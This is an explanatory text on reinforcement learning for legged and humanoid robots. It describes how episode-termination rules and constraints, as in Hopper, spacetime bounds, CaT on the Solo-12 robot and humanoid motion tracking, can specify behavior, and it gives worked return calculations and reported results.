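$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

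$R_U$ is the highest reward available in a state where failure is unavoidable. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leads to such a state, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a viable state. $V_{\min}$ is the return that the best safe policy gets from the worst viable state.

With the same reward $c$ at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives:

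| Reward per step | Penalty needed to make staying up the best policy |
|---|---|
| +1 | None |
| 0 | Anything above 0 |
| −1 | Anything above 99 |

These results agree with the earlier arithmetic on constant rewards.

The penalty may need to be much larger when the robot gets more reward by failing than by staying safe. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf that loses 1 per unit of time while driving, gains 1 per unit of time while falling off, and gets 0 while waiting at the far end. In the settings they plotted, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 39 if it takes three, because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives later.

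They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, penalizing the earlier one is better. Hopper's narrow tilt limit does this, since it ends the episode well before the torso reaches the ground.

A penalty above the threshold, however large, doesn't change which safe policy is best. The penalty affects whether the agent stays in the viable set, while the reward determines what it does there. With a reward of zero and any penalty for falling, all four Hopper behaviors remain equally good. Massiani and colleagues similarly treat success and failure as separate concepts, because avoiding failure does not imply success.

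The guarantee applies to exact solutions. Massiani and colleagues note that the analysis no longer holds when a neural network approximates the values, and that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration in practice.

### Loose and tight constraints

A termination rule sometimes changes which policy is best. Sun and colleagues distinguish the loose constraints described earlier, which the best policy without the constraint would already satisfy, from tight constraints, which that policy would violate. In their example of a tight constraint, lava lies between a robot and its goal. Without the constraint, the robot would take the shortest route, through the lava, so it needs a different route if touching lava ends the episode.

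Whether a rule is loose depends on the reward as well as the rule. Hopper's health limits are loose under a speed reward if its fastest movement is an upright hop, but tight if it can travel faster by rolling. If the reward is the same constant in every state, the rule is neither clearly loose nor clearly tight. Without the rule, all policies are equally good, including some that satisfy it, but adding termination makes standing better than lying down.

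### A line that moves at walking speed

A stricter rule can specify forward movement even when the reward is constant. Consider an invented example in which the designer keeps Hopper's health limits, gives a reward of 1 at every step and draws a line that moves forward at 1 m/s. The robot starts on the line, and the episode terminates when the robot is 1 m behind it. With steps of 0.008 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

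| Policy | Steps before termination | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Dive forward at 3 m/s and fall | 50 | 39.5 |
| Hop backward at 1 m/s | 63 | 46.9 |
| Stand or hop in place | 125 | 71.5 |
| Hop forward at 0.5 m/s | 250 | 91.9 |
| Hop forward at 1 m/s or faster | Never | 100 |

Keeping pace with the line is now the best policy, although the reward has no speed term. The rule also gives a standing robot an incentive to step. Under the ordinary limits, it already earns the maximum, so a first step can only reduce its reward. Under the new rule, moving forward at an average of 0.1 m/s would raise its return from 71.5 to about 75.

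The termination rule leaves much of the behavior unspecified. A robot that hops at 3 m/s receives the same reward as one that hops at 1 m/s, and the rule doesn't distinguish a smooth gait from a jerky one. It hardly distinguishes 0.9 m/s from 1 m/s either, because a robot at 0.9 m/s would take 1,250 steps to fall 1 m behind, which is longer than the episode.

Shrinking the gap to 0.1 m would distinguish these two speeds, because the slower robot would then last only 125 steps. But Hopper's speed varies within each hop, so a gap that small might also end the episode of a robot with a good gait.

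The designer would also have to add the distance to the line as an input, because Hopper's default observations leave out its horizontal position. Without that input, a safe state could look identical to one that is a step away from termination.

Under the ordinary speed reward, this rule would not constrain the best gait if that gait is faster than 1 m/s. When the reward is constant, the designer specifies where the robot should go and how fast entirely through the termination rule instead of the reward.

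### Walking and backflips with a reward of 1

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, used this approach on a simulated human figure. The character received 1 for each step in which it stayed within a band around a recorded movement. If it left the band, it received 0 and the episode terminated. The main limits were:

- **Center of mass:** within 0.2 m of the recording in each direction.
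- **Torso and joint angles:** within about 40 degrees.
- **Ends of the limbs:** within 0.5 m.

The band moves with the recording, so it works like the moving line with a second line in front. If the recorded person walks at 1 m/s, a character that stands still leaves the band after 0.2 seconds.

With no reward for imitation, the character learned to walk, run, jump, roll, dance, do cartwheels and do backflips. It could walk for 20 seconds without falling after about 4 million training samples, compared with 24 million for DeepMimic, which rewards similarity to the recording. Training with the band took fewer samples than DeepMimic on six of eight movements, but more on the jump and the backflip.

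The constant reward and the band did not produce these movements alone, because the recording also helped in two other ways. Episodes started from states based on it, and the controller sent the recorded joint angles to the motors, so the network had to learn only corrections. Ma and colleagues say that such a controller speeds up learning considerably, so it may account for part of the advantage over DeepMimic.

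In a closer comparison, this controller was trained with an imitation reward instead of the band. On a break dance with two full turns in the air, the character reproduced the turns when trained with the band but not when trained with the imitation reward. With a reward for similarity, an agent can give up some reward on a difficult part and continue, whereas skipping the turns under the band ends the episode.

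Ma and colleagues also varied the width of the band. Widening it made the walk noticeably more relaxed but changed the cartwheel little, because few ways of moving complete a cartwheel. The same amount of freedom can therefore leave much of a walk open while almost fully specifying a cartwheel.

With a looser band, they then multiplied the survival reward by a reward for using more or less energy, or for keeping the body compact or spread out, and the character found new styles of the same movement. When they replaced the band with an imitation reward, most attempts failed, produced an unstable movement or produced no new style. With the band, the termination rule defined which movements counted as the skill, and the reward selected among them.

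### Constraints on a real four-legged robot

In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) used termination to set dozens of limits for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. They trained it in simulation, then tested it on real stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body.

Their method replaces the usual all-or-nothing ending with a probability $\delta$ that future reward stops:

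$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The term $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations. The clip function keeps their ratio between 0 and 1. The designer sets $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability that limit $i$ can produce. At each step, the program multiplies the current reward and all future reward by $1-\delta$. It doesn't reset the simulator, so the robot can continue and learn to recover.

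Suppose that the reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so that a robot with no violations has a return of 100. Violations lower it as follows:

| $\delta$ during a violation | One violation, then none | Violation at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Chane-Sane and colleagues imposed more than 60 limits on the robot. They set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for feet that hit the ground with more than 50 newtons of force. For the other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Some of these protect the robot, such as a maximum torque of 3 newton-meters per joint. Others shape its gait on flat ground, such as keeping the body within 0.1 radians of level and having two feet on the ground.

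A robot could satisfy the limits on forces and collisions by standing still, so the designer also has to specify that it should travel. Chane-Sane and colleagues tried this in two ways. One version rewarded the robot for matching a commanded velocity. The other made velocity a constraint, with a tolerance of 0.2 m/s. Each percentage in the table comes from 40 attempts on the real robot, ten for each of four training seeds, except for the last column, which gives the share of time with too much torque in any joint:

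| Version | Stairs, forward | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Excess torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Velocity as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Gait limits active everywhere | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The robot succeeded in 90.6% of attempts on average when velocity was a constraint, compared with 79.4% when it was a reward. The method therefore doesn't need a velocity reward, but its formula still needs some positive reward for violations to reduce.

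Most of the difference came from climbing stairs sideways, which the robot trained with the velocity reward often would not attempt. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the robot trained with the constraint explored riskier movements to meet its commanded velocity, which would also explain its higher torques. The constraint may also penalize stopping more heavily, because a robot that stops loses a share of all its future reward, whereas under the velocity reward it loses some reward for that step.

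A rule can exclude movements that the task requires, as the last row of the table shows. The robot has to tilt its body to climb the platform, but the gait limits forbid this, so Chane-Sane and colleagues switched those limits off on rough ground. In another test, they added a maximum body height, and the robot learned to walk in a crouch.

### Termination on tracking error

Recent work on humanoid robots often terminates an episode when the robot strays too far from a recorded human movement. These methods usually reward accurate tracking as well, so they don't show what the termination rule could achieve with a constant reward. The limits each designer chose still indicate what they wanted to fix and what they left free.

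The robot in *TaskNPoint* (2026) learns movements such as a tennis backhand. An episode ends if any of several body parts drops more than 0.25 m below its height in the recording, or if the body's orientation exceeds 0.8 radians. The rule does not limit sideways position, because the robot may have to move to a slightly different target than the recorded one.

A robot that handles objects has to do more than follow the body movement. *SimGenHOI* (2025) also ends the episode when the object is on average more than 0.5 m from its intended position, or when the robot loses an expected contact for more than 10 frames. Without these conditions, a robot could drop a box and continue the carrying movements, and the drop would not end the episode.

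*Stubborn* (2026) compares three termination rules for a humanoid that has to track movements and recover from falls. The default rule ends the episode with some probability at each step where the tracking error is too large. The second gives the robot a fixed period to recover, and the third never ends the episode for tracking error, though it keeps the time limit. By the end of training, the first two rules led to better recovery than the third, whether the test allowed an error of 0.15 m or 0.25 m.

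The fixed recovery period also created a loophole. The robot sometimes stood still while the recording moved past a difficult part, then resumed tracking when the movement became easier. It avoided termination as long as it was back within the limits before the deadline. Waiting is riskier under the default rule because the episode can end at any step during the wait.

Termination can distort the evaluation of a tracker too. If the average error covers only the time before the episode ends, a robot that fails early is scored almost entirely on the easy opening of the movement. *HIGenNTO* (2026) avoids this by playing every movement to its last frame and recording when a termination would have occurred.

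### When the rule is too strict to learn from

The main objection to tight rules is that they can prevent the agent from learning the behavior they specify. An untrained robot breaks a strict rule almost immediately, which ends the episode before it can experience much else. Chane-Sane and colleagues saw this when they set $\delta$ to 1 for every violation. The robot earned no reward in training on flat ground, whereas the version with graded $\delta$ earned 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

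One proposed explanation for the strict version's failure is that the robot always violated some constraint at the start of training. If every policy the robot tries has a return of zero, the returns don't indicate which changes would help. Hopper's health limits don't cause this problem because the robot starts inside them, and even random actions keep it there for a short time. A rule is easier to learn from when an untrained agent can satisfy it for a while and then gradually extend that time.

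Graded termination addresses this by penalizing a small violation less than a large one. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead tightened the limit while training the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Episodes initially ended when the robot was 1.5 m from the recorded movement, and by the end of training the limit was 0.3 m. The paper explains that a robot learning to jump often fails early on and then learns to stay on the ground to avoid landing penalties. With the wide limit, it can first learn to balance. The method also kept rewards for tracking and a large penalty for termination.

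A designer can also relax the rule only during recovery. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) normally ends the episode as soon as tracking fails, but it gives a recovering robot three seconds to get back within the limits so that it can practice getting up. The extra time could also encourage the kind of waiting seen in *Stubborn*, though only during recovery.

Sun and colleagues kept the strict rule and instead gave the agent the memory of recent steps described earlier. In a driving task that allowed a certain number of costly contacts per episode, they also tried a stricter rule that ended the episode at the first contact. The car trained this way had fewer contacts and earned more reward than one trained to track its remaining allowance, so strictness alone doesn't make a rule hard to learn from.

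Designers can also specify a task through constraints without ending episodes. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward function with a set of constraints and used Lagrange multipliers to adjust each constraint's weight automatically during training. A robot with six wheels on telescopic legs learned to stand up this way, which was difficult to learn with hand-designed rewards. Chane-Sane and colleagues caution that methods of this type are often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings.
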